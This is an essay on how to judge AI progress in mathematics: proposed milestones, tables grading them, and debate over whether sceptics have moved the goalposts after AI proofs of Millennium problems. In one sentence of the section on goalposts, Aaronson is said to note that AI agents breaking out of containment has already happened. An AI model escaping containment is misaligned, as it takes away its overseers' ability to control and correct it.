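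These milestones are better tests of the parts of research that come before a proof, but they can't yet be used to settle a bet because Litt named no judge or date. One could test a definition by counting how many mathematicians unconnected to its developers use it in their own theorems within three years. Alpöge's "right definition" could be the first candidate.

A sustained research programme without human direction would be a still broader test. Organisers could give a system a field, a budget and a year, but no list of problems. Specialists could then compare its work with that of a good research group without knowing which was which. The organisers would need to run the system themselves, as First Proof did, to be sure that nobody was steering it. The successes of 2026 are little evidence of how a system would do, because people posed the questions.

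Another proposal is ambitious but covers only problem solving. Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* is a prediction market on whether AI will be able to solve any written problem that "a team of Fields medalists" can. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Traders put the probability at 18% in September 2025.

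| Milestone | Proposed by | Judge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals*-level number theory papers | Besiroglu and Litt, March 2025 | Litt | Litt conceded in August |
| Help in solving a Millennium problem | LEAP, August 2025 | Clay and five specialists | Proofs exist, but the wait has years to run |
| Solving a Millennium problem independently | Metaculus, October 2024 | A peer-reviewed journal | Probably not met |
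| One of 129 conjectures | Manifold, 2025 | Most mathematicians | Apparently met in July |
| Any problem that a team of Fields medallists can solve | Manifold, 2025 | The market's author | Not shown |
| A new definition or the right question | Litt, February 2026 | Nobody named | Too early to judge |
| A research programme without human direction | No agreed version | Nobody named | Untested |

The next table grades the same milestones. The last column is a judgement about how much success would reveal about ability outside mathematics.

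| Milestone | Fixed beforehand | Requires autonomy | Limits cost | Clarity of judging | Evidence beyond mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals*-level papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium: one expert's opinion | Medium |
| Help with a Millennium problem | Yes | No | No | Medium: experts must guess what people could have done alone | Low |
| Independent Millennium solution | Yes | Yes | No | High | Low |
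| One of 129 conjectures | Yes | Yes | No | High | Low |
| Any problem for Fields medallists | Yes | Yes | No | Low: nobody can test every problem | Medium |
| Definition or question | No | Not stated | No | Low | High |
| Research programme | No | Yes | No | Low | High |

The milestones that are easiest to judge tell us least about AI's ability to do other work, probably because current training methods also work best on precise, checkable questions. Of those who proposed milestones, only Besiroglu and Litt limited the cost. Daily Baltic estimates that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search cost at least $10 million, a hundred times Besiroglu and Litt's budget for one paper.

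### Whether sceptics have moved the goalposts

Twenty years ago, many computer scientists thought there would be plenty of warning before AI became dangerous. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that the signs that it was time to panic included AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major mathematical problems, even Millennium problems. Now that these things have happened, he has lost patience with a "neverending shell game" in which people say nobody ever doubted the latest achievement, then name another that would really convince them.

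The usual reply is that the early milestones were poor proxies, and that people found this out only when AI reached them. The creator of the Manifold market about Fields medallists has been open about changing his mind in this way. Until 2022, he was sure that explaining jokes would require AGI, and until recently he thought the same about solving any problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve. He wrote in advance that if a system without general intelligence could do this, it would be "another big update".

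The charge of moving the goalposts is fair against some sceptics, depending on what they said before, but unfair against those who discounted the olympiad gold and asked for research instead. A mathematician on the LEAP panel wrote in the summer of 2025 that gifted students solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Litt drew a similar distinction that July, and he paid up more than three years early when the research results came.

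The charge is harder to answer for some of the panel's other sceptics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many gave low probabilities because they thought a Millennium problem would need "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and that some said today's type of AI could not solve one at all. After the proofs of 2026, they can either accept that AI makes conceptual breakthroughs or say that some of these problems did not need any. There is evidence for the second view, since experts had expected the strategy of the unforced Navier–Stokes proof to work. But sceptics who take this view were wrong about what Millennium problems test, and should not cite the unsolved ones as proof that AI lacks creativity.

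Gary Marcus's record is mixed. According to Todd, former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had a better point in August 2026, when he complained that OpenAI had not compared Astra with other models. Within a day of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge had used the publicly available Claude Fable 5 to solve half of the ten problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

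That was a fair criticism of the claim that Astra was a leap forward. But as Mowshowitz replied, Alpöge's experiment shows that Fable 5 is better at mathematics than people had thought, not that Astra is worse. Fable 5 also had an advantage over Astra, because everyone knew by then that the problems could be solved, and Alpöge knew which ones to choose.

People can also lower their opinion of a problem after AI has solved it. Epoch AI tries to prevent this in its Open Problems collection by having contributors rate each problem's importance in advance. According to Epoch AI, Will Brian had rated his hypergraph question "Moderately Interesting". Epoch AI dropped the question after AI solved it, which is the kind of revision that makes believers suspicious.

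Aaronson's side also has a selection problem. Mowshowitz points out that AI could have surprised people in many ways, so each new result is bound to be something they did not expect so soon. If people name 20 independent milestones and each has a 5% chance of being reached this year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be. One surprise is therefore weak evidence that progress as a whole is faster than expected. This argument does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out in advance. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who says that before November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

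Some people now propose judging AI by how little training it needs on each kind of task. Nabeel Qureshi, whom Mowshowitz quotes in his post on Astra, argues that a true AGI would not need enormous amounts of reinforcement learning on expert financial models to become as good as an average investment banker. Mowshowitz thinks such arguments are partly a shift of the goalposts and partly a real discovery about what intelligence involves. Unlike a list of famous theorems, this standard is at least about generality. But outsiders could use it as a milestone only if they knew how much a model had been trained on each kind of task.

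Aaronson regards P versus NP as the greatest problem left. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the week after the Riemann proof, the chance of an answer before 2028 implied by a real-money market rose from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. An AI proof would be an extraordinary achievement, and Lean could probably confirm it. But P versus NP is another precise question that people have already posed, so anyone who thinks the Riemann proof is weak evidence of ability outside mathematics would have the same reason to discount this one, and should say now whether they would.
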